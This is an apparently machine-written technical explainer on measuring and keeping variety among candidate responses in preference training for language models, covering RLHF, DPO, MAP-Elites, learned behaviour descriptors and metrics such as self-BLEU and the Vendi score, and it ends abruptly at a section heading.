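# Measuring and maintaining behavioural diversity in preference data for alignment training

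## How preference training works, and what quality-diversity search adds

A language model that has only been pretrained can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer people the way they want. Preference training is a common way to fix this. Developers sample a candidate set of several responses to each prompt, have a judge (a person or another language model) compare them, and train the model to favour the kind of response the judge preferred. The judge can choose only from the candidate set, so which responses it includes partly determines what the model can learn.

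Quality-diversity search comes from evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that develops solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting them. It looks for many good solutions that differ in ways the user specifies, whereas an ordinary search looks for the single best one. Researchers now apply it to the text that language models write and to the data those models are trained on.

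### From candidate responses to a trained model

The classic recipe for preference training is the one OpenAI used in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response, but these pairs overlap heavily because they cover only nine responses. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from each prompt together.

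The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a usable theory of their choices has to leave room for chance. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response a number, its reward, and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

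Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, rising to 88% for two points and 95% for three. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change it.

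Nobody can observe these rewards, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate them from the pairs. Its training loss on one pair, with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the model scores the two responses equally, 0.13 when it scores the chosen response two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores the chosen response two points lower. Training adjusts the network until the average loss over all pairs is low. That average doesn't include responses that nobody sampled, so the reward model can still score them, but only by extrapolation.

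The language model itself, which the literature calls the policy, then trains against the reward model. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and its objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the responses that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces. The right-hand term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how many times more likely the policy makes each of its responses than the reference model does, then averages the natural logarithm of that ratio over responses. A response that has become ten times more likely contributes 2.3β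 to the penalty. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model and the less it can change to increase reward.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The penalty keeps the policy producing the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

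Their own contribution, direct preference optimization or DPO, removes the separate reward model. The derivation is short. For any reward function, mathematicians can write down the policy that maximises the RLHF objective exactly. Turn that formula round, and it gives the reward in terms of the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

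The term $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. Put what remains into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

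Here $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. The policy should raise the probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference model, more than that of the rejected one. Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the drift penalty is still present, through the reference model inside the loss.

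With β at 0.1, an 88% predicted preference for the chosen response means that the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of about 500 million. The factor can be this large because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of hundreds of word fragments, so small shifts in each one compound.

### Where the candidates come from

The original form of DPO uses a fixed dataset, and the responses in it may come from any source. Responses are on-policy if the developer samples them from the model in training, and off-policy if they come from other models or earlier versions of the same model. Many teams now work in rounds, each time sampling candidates from the current model, labelling them and training on them. Ouyang and colleagues described such a loop in 2022, although most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement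 learning.

Whether on-policy or off-policy data works better depends on the model. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on each kind of data, using the same reward model to label every pair. They measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers, correcting for length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began at 24.6% and rose to 34.0% after one round of on-policy data, compared with 27.7% after off-policy data. Zephyr began much lower, at 8.1%, and improved more with off-policy data (20.8%) than with on-policy data (13.7%). Phi-2, the smallest of the three, hardly improved with off-policy data and got slightly worse with on-policy data. Over two rounds, Zephyr did best with off-policy data followed by on-policy data, reaching 33.3%.

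Sun and colleagues conclude that a model gains most from varied candidates early in alignment and from high-quality candidates later. That may well be right, but the comparison alone doesn't establish it, because candidates written by other models differ from the model's own in quality as well as variety.

### Three things called diversity

Papers on training data use "diversity" to mean at least three different things, and a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

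Prompt diversity means variety in what users or developers ask. Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026) pursue it in *DéjàQ*, a system that evolves a collection of mathematics problems while a model trains on them. It sorts the problems by setting (scientific, economic, recreational and so on) and keeps those that the model solves only some of the time. Each problem has a known answer, and the system is not designed to produce varied responses to any one problem.

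Annotator diversity means variety among the people who judge. It matters because people disagree. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* and found wide differences within every country in the values people wanted a chatbot's answers to express.

The subject here is diversity of candidates, meaning variety among the responses to one prompt. Zhang and colleagues show why a varied panel of annotators cannot replace it. They imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like an answer that affirms their faith, others a secular one. If the model hardly ever writes the religious answer, annotators don't get to choose it, and the preference does not appear in the data.

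Zhang and colleagues then tested the point on a real dataset, PRISM, which was built with 1,500 annotators and responses from 21 models. They relabelled the responses with an AI judge that always favoured one chosen value, such as traditional over secular-rational. Models trained on these labels beat their untrained originals at a rate close to chance, because the responses in each set favoured similar values and gave the judge almost nothing to choose between. When a single model wrote four deliberately different responses to each prompt, the win rates rose to about 70–90%.

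The same judge labelled the data and graded the outcome, so the experiment measures whether a model can learn a preference. It is strong evidence on that question, but real users might not have liked the results. More annotators, or more consistent ones, would not have helped.

### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

Researchers in evolutionary computation encountered a related problem long before it appeared in language models. A search that always keeps the highest-scoring candidate tends to settle early on one kind of solution, even when a better kind could be reached by first going through some poor ones.

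Lehman and Stanley (2011) proposed a drastic remedy in *Abandoning Objectives*: drop the score and reward only what is new. Their method, novelty search, needs a behaviour descriptor, a function that records what kind of solution a solution is, apart from how good it is. For a robot in a maze they used the place where the robot stopped. The novelty of a solution is its average distance, in descriptor terms, to its $k$ nearest neighbours among current solutions and an archive of earlier novel ones:

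$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

where $x$ is now a solution and the $\mu_i$ are those neighbours. A solution in a sparse region scores high, and if it passes a threshold it joins the archive.

In a maze full of dead ends that led close to the goal, a search that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, and random selection succeeded in 4. Novelty search, which ignored the goal, succeeded in 39.

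The result does not carry over easily to text. Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search avoids wandering endlessly because the world limits what can happen. For example, a robot can stop in only so many places. Text has no such limits, so a reply to a grieving user could be novel because it is rude or written in Morse code.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, which brings quality back into the search. The user chooses a measure of quality and a few descriptor dimensions, then divides each dimension into bands. The bands form a grid, called the archive, in which each cell holds its elite, the best item of that kind found so far. After placing some initial items in their cells, the algorithm repeatedly picks an elite at random, makes a modified copy, determines which cell the copy belongs to, and scores it. The copy is stored in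 that cell if the cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the current elite.

In the earlier example of the grieving user, we can sort replies by tone (tender, even or brisk) and by content (spiritual, secular, or open to either reading). The replies and scores out of ten below are invented. The archive starts with two secular replies, a tender one that scores 7 ("I'm so sorry. Grief takes the time it takes.") and a brisk one that scores 5 ("See a doctor if you can't sleep.").

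In step one, the algorithm picks the tender reply and prompts a language model for a variation. The model returns "I'm so sorry. I hope your faith can carry you for a while." This reply is tender and spiritual. It scores 6, which is lower than its parent, but the algorithm adds it because its cell is empty.

In step two, the algorithm picks the brisk reply and changes it to "See a doctor if you can't sleep, and say yes to one offer of help this week." The new reply falls in the same cell as its parent and replaces it, because it scores 6 and the parent scored 5.

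In step three, the search picks the tender spiritual reply and varies it to produce "Ring your priest, imam or rabbi today. Many congregations run grief groups." This new reply is brisk and spiritual, scores 7, and fills another empty cell. A search that kept only its top scorer would have discarded this reply's parent two steps earlier.

In step four, the algorithm varies the tender secular reply and gets "So sorry. Time heals all wounds." This reply scores 4, and the cell already holds one that scored 7, so the algorithm discards the new reply.

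| | Spiritual | Open | Secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender | 6 (step one) | empty | 7 (at the start) |
| Even | empty | empty | empty |
| Brisk | 7 (step three) | empty | 6 (step two, replacing a 5) |

The archive has improved considerably by the standard of quality-diversity search, even though its best score, the usual measure, is still 7. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as the sum, over all cells, of the best quality found in each. In the example, that sum has risen from 12 to 26, and cell coverage, the share of cells with an occupant, has risen from two ninths to four ninths. The RLHF objective has no such term. Apart from the drift penalty, it is an average of rewards, so a policy that gave every grieving user the same excellent reply could score very well on it.

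### What carries over to language models, and what might not

The search needs a way to vary, sort and score pieces of writing. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) used language models for all three. In one test, the models wrote stories about a spy and a politician and sorted them into a grid by genre (romance to horror) and ending (happy to tragic). The method filled more of the grid with good stories than a search for quality alone did. Each run took 2,000 iterations. Such large numbers are typical, and *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) treats the number of evaluations that MAP-Elites needs as its central problem. No team will pay people to grade 2,000 replies to a single prompt, so in practice a model has to do the scoring.

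Mouret and Clune note that a cell may be empty either because nothing of that kind can exist or because the search has failed to find it. With text, a more likely problem is a cell filled with a poor candidate, because the standard algorithm lets anything into an empty cell. Coverage can then rise while the candidates get worse, unless the designer sets a minimum standard for entry.

More basically, the search may not be needed. Mouret and Clune concede that MAP-Elites would be unnecessary if one could directly produce a solution for any chosen cell, because one could then fill every cell in turn. For robots that is impossible, as nobody knows in advance which blueprint yields a tall, light, efficient machine. But a language model will usually try to write a brisk, spiritual reply if asked, and Zhang and colleagues got their varied candidates with a two-sentence prompt. For a grid of nine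 cells, prompting is probably enough. The search is easier to justify when the grid is large, when a model's replies miss the requested cell, or when the easiest way to get a good reply of one kind is to start from a reply of another kind.

Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) found some support for it in *EliteReplay*, which builds an archive of correct database queries for each question before training begins. They ask for a particular approach but file each query under the approach it actually takes. Their search more than doubled the number of occupied cells from the initial samples and found more distinct solutions than direct sampling did. Database queries are far easier to score than condolences because a computer can check a query by running it.

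The choice of axes is a separate difficulty. Ding and colleagues learn them from human judgments of similarity instead of fixing them by hand.

### Three questions

Zhang and colleagues found experimentally that the diversity of candidates changes what a model learns when the values in question almost never appear in ordinary samples. But most preference data concerns everyday qualities such as clarity and accuracy, where four ordinary samples may already differ enough for a judge to tell them apart.

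In on-policy training, the current policy generates the candidate responses for the next round, so any diversity loss (a fall in the variety of a model's responses to the same prompt) carries over into that round's data. The starting model's responses often have little variety already. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, gave about 18 different shades when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue. Some evidence suggests that an archive can slow the loss. Moussa and colleagues mixed a small amount of training on their archived solutions into reinforcement learning, and the model kept 62% of the correct strategies it had used before, compared with 34–39% with other methods.

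Searching for diverse responses can expose errors in the reward model, but only if someone reads the replies it scores highly. Reward models are accurate only near the responses they were trained on, which is partly why the drift penalty exists. Further away, they score some kinds of response wrongly because nothing in their training data corrected the error. A search that fills unusual cells will reach such responses, and a high score on a plainly bad reply would reveal the error. But the reward model itself usually judges which reply is best in each cell, so a search can fill its archive with wrongly scored replies and report them as elites.

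## Choosing the ways in which responses should differ

In the example of the grieving user, the archive sorted replies by tone and by whether they were spiritual. Suppose the designer had sorted by tone and length instead. The tender secular reply and the tender spiritual one are about equally long, so they would have competed for the same cell. The algorithm would have kept the secular reply, which scored 7, and discarded the spiritual one, which scored 6 but was the parent of the brisk spiritual reply that later scored 7. Changing the behaviour descriptor therefore changes the archive, even if the search and the scores stay the same. Novelty and cell coverage also depend on the descriptor.

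There are four main ways to measure how responses differ. A designer can write the measure by hand or have a language model score each response. A program can also learn the measure, either from people's judgments of similarity or from unlabelled data.

### Axes that a designer names

Hand-written descriptors take little effort to use and are stable, and anyone can see what a cell means. They work best when a program can compute the property. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) describes a piece of code by its complexity, its length and its style (iterative, recursive, functional or library-based). In a manual check of 200 samples, the program had identified the style correctly 93.5% of the time.

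The method combines these features with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It compresses the embedding to two numbers, $b_{\text{sem}}$, and joins them to the hand-written features, $b_{\text{exp}}$:

$$b = \big[\sqrt{\alpha}\; b_{\text{sem}},\ \sqrt{1-\alpha}\; b_{\text{exp}}\big]$$

The square roots make the squared distance between two programs a weighted average of the squared distances on the two parts, with weight α on meaning.

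Using embeddings alone would avoid the need for hand-written features, but their individual coordinates have no clear meaning. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) raises this objection and adds that there are millions of embedding models to choose from. In response, it fixed a set of diversity metrics before looking at the stories it compared.

A program can't easily compute tone or viewpoint, but a language model can score them, as in the spy stories of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*. The designer still chooses the axes, but writes them as questions for the model. The model's scores can be unreliable, however. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) calls it circular to have language models rate the similarity of language models' outputs, since they prefer text like their own and their ratings change with the wording of the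 question. A descriptor should also be independent of quality, but in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), a language model often rated sets of poor responses as less diverse.

The language model could also propose the axes. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) applies this idea to robot tasks and reports that it is easy to get a descriptor that seems relevant, but much harder to get one that both helps the search and produces useful variety.

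### Learning the axes from human judgments

People can say which things are more alike, even though they often can't name the dimensions on which those things differ. Quality Diversity through Human Feedback (QDHF), the method of Ding and colleagues, builds a descriptor from these similarity judgments.

A judge sees three items and says whether the second or the third is more like the first. A feature extractor turns each item into a list of numerical features, 512 for an image. A latent projection then reduces these features to two weighted sums, which give the item's position in the archive. Training has to find weights that put items close together when people find them similar.

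If the judge said that item 1 is more like item 2 than item 3, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\big)$$

where the $z$'s are the three positions, $D$ is the distance between two of them and $m$ is a fixed margin. The loss is called contrastive because it compares a similar pair with a dissimilar one. With a margin of 1, distances of 2 to the similar item and 5 to the dissimilar one give a loss of 0. If the dissimilar item is only 2.5 away, the loss is 0.5, and training moves it further off or brings the similar one closer.

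The first judgments concern random items, most of them poor, and the axes that separate poor items may not separate good ones. QDHF therefore updates the projection at the start of the run and after 10%, 25% and 50% of it, using a quarter of the judgment budget each time. People compare items from the current archive, the projection trains on their answers, and the search restarts from the current items with the new axes.

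Ding and colleagues tested the method in three domains. The first two were a robot arm with ten joints and a robot in a maze, where the true descriptor was known to be the final position of the arm's tip or of the robot. A program compared these positions in place of a human judge, giving 1,000 judgments for the arm and 200 for the maze. The table gives the QD score, which is the sum of the best quality in each cell of a grid of true positions.

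| Descriptor | Arm: everything found | Arm: final archive | Maze: everything found | Maze: final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Judgments collected only at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Best label-free variant | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |

Over a full run, QDHF found almost as much as a search given the true descriptor. Its final archive kept much less, because the learned cells did not match the true ones and good items displaced each other. In the maze, its final archive scored no better than those of the simpler methods. A team using such a search to produce candidates would benefit from saving everything it generates, not only the elites.

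The third domain was image generation, where no true descriptor exists. DreamSim, a model of visual similarity trained on human judgments, supplied 10,000 answers in place of people. The team compared QDHF with a baseline that generated the same number of images at random and kept those that best matched the prompt. QDHF's images matched the prompt about as well and were further apart, with an average distance of 0.517 against 0.405. DreamSim also measured that distance, so the blind user study is better evidence. Users found QDHF's set more diverse in 67% of comparisons and the baseline's in 25%. They preferred QDHF's set in 58% and the baseline's in 32%. However, users didn't always prefer more variety. For the prompt of an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most found QDHF's images more diverse, but more than half preferred the baseline's.

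### A second method, and what the comparison tested

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, developed a similar method, DivHF, at about the same time. Their judge also sees three items, but picks both the most similar pair and the most different pair, which puts all three pairs in order. The loss applies the Bradley-Terry model to similarities instead of rewards. If items 1 and 2 are the most similar pair and items 1 and 3 the most different, the loss is

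$$-\log \sigma\big(\lambda\,[\,s_{12} - s_{13}\,]\big)$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two items' descriptors and λ sets how strongly a difference counts. QDHF's loss drops to zero once a pair is far enough apart, but this one never quite does, so training continues to separate pairs that are already in the right order.

The tests used four simulated walking robots and 25,000 triples per method. A program answered the questions based on the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground. On new triples, DivHF put all three pairs in the right order 31–72% of the time, depending on the robot. The same system with QDHF's loss did so 31–61% of the time, and an autoencoder, a network that learns only to compress and reconstruct its input, did so 17–37% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

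When Wang and colleagues used these descriptors in MAP-Elites, DivHF's loss achieved a higher QD score than QDHF's on three of the four robots. But they changed only the loss and trained every descriptor once, in advance, which left out QDHF's repeated updating. That updating had raised the score on the arm from 54.5 to 72.5. The experiment therefore favours DivHF's loss but is little evidence about which complete method is better. Both losses led to much lower QD scores than the true descriptor, which scored on average about two and a half times as high as DivHF.

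Accuracy on held-out judgments may not reliably show when a team has collected enough of them. Ding and colleagues found that it tracked the QD score closely on the arm, but on one of the walking robots, a simplified version of DivHF with 35% accuracy achieved a much higher QD score than the full version with 56%.

### Learning the axes without labels

Label-free methods don't need judgments. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) trains a network to compress a raw record of what each solution did, such as a picture of where a robot ended up. The network also learns a set of reference points, each defining a cell, and a new solution goes into the cell whose point is nearest. Every five iterations, the network trains on the newest data and the algorithm sorts the archived solutions into cells again.

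A hand-made grid of positions had a higher QD score than the learned grid in an open room. The learned grid did better in an L-shaped maze, because the hand-made one had cells for places the robot could never reach. That advantage could matter for text, where a designer may well specify combinations that no sensible response can satisfy.

But someone still has to choose the raw data. Using a picture of the robot's final position already assumes that position matters, and Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis acknowledge that the results depend on the data and the network's design. If the raw data were embeddings of chatbot responses, the largest differences might be in length or layout, which few users care about. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) instead uses how often a controller visits each situation and what it does there. That suits the control tasks in the paper's experiments, but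 a single written reply has no obvious equivalent.

The experiments with QDHF, DivHF and label-free descriptors used robots, control tasks and images, not written responses, and usually replaced the human judge with a program. For text, it is currently safer to have a designer name the axes and a language model score responses on them, with people checking a sample of the scores.

### What should vary depends on the task

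No fixed set of axes suits every prompt. Two solutions to a maths problem should reach the same result, though their methods may differ, while two stories should differ in plot or setting. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2026) sorts tasks into eight kinds and defines what counts as functional diversity (differences that matter to the user) for each.

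| Kind of task | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
| Several right answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe die. | The option |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Open-ended problem | Design a comfortable, low-energy room. | The solution or approach |
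| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Plot, genre, tone and so on |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The viewpoint |

To test the scheme, 22 annotators marked 105 pairs of responses as the same or meaningfully different. Half of them saw the definitions and half did not, and the two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90. The definitions therefore seem close to what people already have in mind. Verdicts from language models that used the definitions had correlations of 0.90–0.94 with those of the uninstructed annotators, compared with 0.78 for the distance between embeddings and 0.63 for differences in vocabulary.

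The language models' advantage over embeddings comes mainly from tasks with definite answers. On creative writing, two of the three models did worse than embeddings. Each kind of task had only 15 pairs. The study left out maths because several annotators could not follow the solutions.

The annotators agreed only 74% of the time on creative writing, so learning a descriptor for stories from human judgments is risky. When Ding and colleagues reversed 20% of the simulated judgments for the robot arm, the QD score of the final archive fell from 56.4 to 35.4.

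### How a poor choice goes wrong

The most common mistake is to count differences in wording as diversity. Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4o for advice and opinions, collecting five responses to each prompt. On average, two responses to the same prompt shared only 29% of their combined vocabulary, so they would look varied in an archive sorted by vocabulary. But the five responses together contained an average of only 1.2 distinct viewpoints.

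Human judgments can introduce the same confusion, because people asked "which two are more alike?" aren't told whether wording counts. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) has people rate what a pair of responses say separately from how they say it. A team collecting judgments for a learned descriptor could do the same.

A second mistake is to reward errors. When Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4o for five "different" responses to questions with one right answer, it gave 1.9 distinct answers on average, so some had to be wrong. When the instruction said that the answer should stay the same, the average fell to 1.0. This remedy depends on the model recognising the kind of task. The three commercial models did so for 82–86% of prompts, but two small open models did so for only about half.

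Jain and colleagues' training experiments show the same problem on a larger scale. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a reward model for 1,000 steps, using either DPO or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-4o then counted how many of five responses were functionally different. They conclude that functional diversity did not collapse after preference training and sometimes rose.

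The conclusion rests partly on averages over different kinds of task, and the figures for each kind are less reassuring. The table shows the runs' results on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The runs in the last two rows used DARLING, which multiplies a response's reward by how much the response differs from the others in its group.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | One right answer | Open-ended problem | Encyclopedia question | Creative writing | Advice or opinion |
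|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.45 | 2.68 | 2.00 | 2.51 | 1.78 |
| GRPO | 4.00 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.67 | 1.36 |
| DARLING, one definition of difference | 4.26 | 2.52 | 2.13 | 3.53 | 1.89 |
| DARLING, a definition for each task | 3.89 | 4.46 | 4.00 | 4.36 | 3.32 |

After GRPO, variety fell in all four of the more open-ended kinds of task. It rose in the four with checkable answers, and rose most on questions with one right answer, where users would not want it. The untrained model had answered only about 3% of these questions correctly, so training probably replaced one repeated wrong answer with several different ones. A measure that ignored the type of task would have counted this as a gain in diversity. With a more balanced set of prompts, GRPO did less harm. Creative writing kept its variety (2.58), though variety on open-ended problems still fell to 1.50.

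The last two rows differ mainly in how they define a difference between responses, and that choice had a large effect on the open-ended tasks. For questions with one right answer, the task-specific version rewarded giving the same answer, but the model still gave 3.89 different answers. The experiments were exploratory and used one small model. GPT-4o both supplied the task-specific reward and did the final counting, so part of the improvement may reflect its preferences.

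The hardest mistake to notice is omitting the dimension on which people disagree. When Jain and colleagues asked three commercial models whether cities should prioritise cars or public transit, all three favoured transit by default. If such responses were sorted only by tone and length, a search could reach full coverage without producing one argument for cars, and an annotator who favoured cars would have no response supporting that view to choose. When the prompt asked for different viewpoints, GPT-4o did argue that cars should take precedence in cities with scattered populations.

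Learned descriptors do not solve this problem, because people can judge only the differences they see. If no reply to the grieving user mentions faith, people comparing replies three at a time cannot show that faith matters, and later updates help only if the search happens to produce a reply that mentions it. A model used in place of human judges can miss other differences. For the prompt "an image of urban downtown", QDHF produced day and night scenes that otherwise looked much alike, and Ding and colleagues suspect that DreamSim, the model standing in for human judges, did not generalise well to cityscapes.

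People may also disagree about which differences matter. QDHF fits one projection to everyone's judgments, and Wang and colleagues leave this disagreement to future work. A designer who wants to include a contested dimension therefore has to learn about it from users before generating candidates, for instance through a survey like the one by Zhang and colleagues.

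## Measuring the diversity of a set of responses

A behaviour descriptor assigns each response to a kind. A diversity measure turns a set of responses into one number, so a team can compare two candidate sets or check whether training has narrowed a model's answers.

A diversity score can reflect several properties at once. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) separate variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the responses fall across the kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are from each other). They tested 21 embedding-based measures, and none responded to only one of the three. Two sound measures can therefore give conflicting results for the same set. Below, $N$ is the number of responses to a prompt, and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the responses.

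### Differences in wording

The simplest measure, distinct-n, counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or word fragments. If a set contains $T$ n-grams in total and $U$ different ones, then

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{U}{T}$$

The replies "I am so sorry" and "I am here" contain seven words in total and five different ones, so distinct-1 is 0.71.

Long texts keep reusing common words, so distinct-n tends to fall as responses get longer, even if they differ as much as before. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) tries to correct for this. It replaces $T$ with the number of different n-grams that $T$ random draws from a vocabulary of $V$ items would produce on average:

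$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}$$

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) sets $V$ to the size of the model's vocabulary and averages the result over n-grams of one to five tokens. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) raises the vocabulary size to the power $n$.

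For the responses to a single prompt, EAD's correction for length is small. Sixteen responses of 200 tokens contain 3,200 tokens, and 3,200 random draws from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce about 3,150 distinct tokens. EAD is then less than 2% higher than distinct-1. Real text repeats common words far more often than random draws, so length still affects EAD.

Self-BLEU compares the responses with each other. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's n-grams also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU takes each response in turn as the text and the others as the references:

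$$\text{self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}\big(y_i,\ \{y_j : j \neq i\}\big)$$

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports it on a scale of 0 to 100, where lower means more varied.

All three measures miss paraphrase. "Grief takes the time it takes" and "There is no schedule for mourning" share no words but express the same thought. This matters in practice because Karouzos and colleagues found that responses from Olmo 3, an open family of models, often became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning during training. Distinct-n and EAD also pool the n-grams of all responses, so one response that repeats itself lowers the score just as two similar responses do.

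### Differences in meaning

The most common semantic measure is the mean distance between embeddings. If $e_i$ is the embedding of response $i$, then

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The cosine of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal, meaning unrelated. $D$ is therefore 0 when all the responses have the same meaning and 1 when every pair is unrelated.

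This measure becomes less sensitive as variety grows, as Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out. In a large sample spread evenly over unrelated kinds, $D$ is about 0.50 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.88 for eight. Their alternative starts from a matrix $S$ that holds the similarity of every pair of responses. They divide $S$ by $N$, find its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which sum to 1, and take the exponential of their entropy:

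$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

If responses of the same kind are identical and responses of different kinds are unrelated, each kind contributes one eigenvalue equal to its share of the responses, and the Vendi score is the effective number of kinds. The score is 1 when all the responses are identical and $N$ when all are unrelated, and it doubles when the number of equally common kinds doubles.

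The Vendi score also depends on whether traits vary together or independently. Suppose two replies to the grieving user have a similarity of 1 if they share both tone and type of content, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. One set has two tender spiritual replies and two brisk secular ones. Another has one reply for each of the four combinations of tone and content. The mean distance is 0.67 in both sets, but the Vendi score is 2.00 for the first and 2.83 for the second.

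*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the formula to a family of scores of different orders, $q$:

$$\text{VS}_q = \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The original score is the limit as $q$ approaches 1. Higher values of $q$ give more weight to common kinds, and $q = 0$ counts every kind equally, however rare.

Embeddings may place two opposed opinions close together because they share a topic. A language-inference model can separate them. It is a classifier that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, average the result over both directions to get a similarity $s_{ij}$, and compute

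$$D_{\text{NLI}} = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}$$

The score is near 0 when the responses entail each other, near 1 when they are logically unconnected, and above 1 when contradiction outweighs entailment. If the classifier gives two responses a 70% chance of contradiction and a 10% chance of entailment in both directions, the pair scores 1.6.

A high score may reflect a second viewpoint or a mistake, and Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell which they found on contested questions. Compatible but different pieces of advice score about 1, and so do two irrelevant replies. Because the classifier was built for single sentences, Karouzos and colleagues compare the first sentence of one reply with the first sentence of the other, the second with the second, and so on. Two replies that make the same points in a different order can therefore look different.

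None of these measures shows whether the responses are unusual, since four candidates may differ from each other and still all be common replies for the model. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) measures novelty separately, as the distance from a response to the closest of several reference responses from a base model. For preference data, the references could be responses from earlier rounds.

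### Counting kinds and adding up quality

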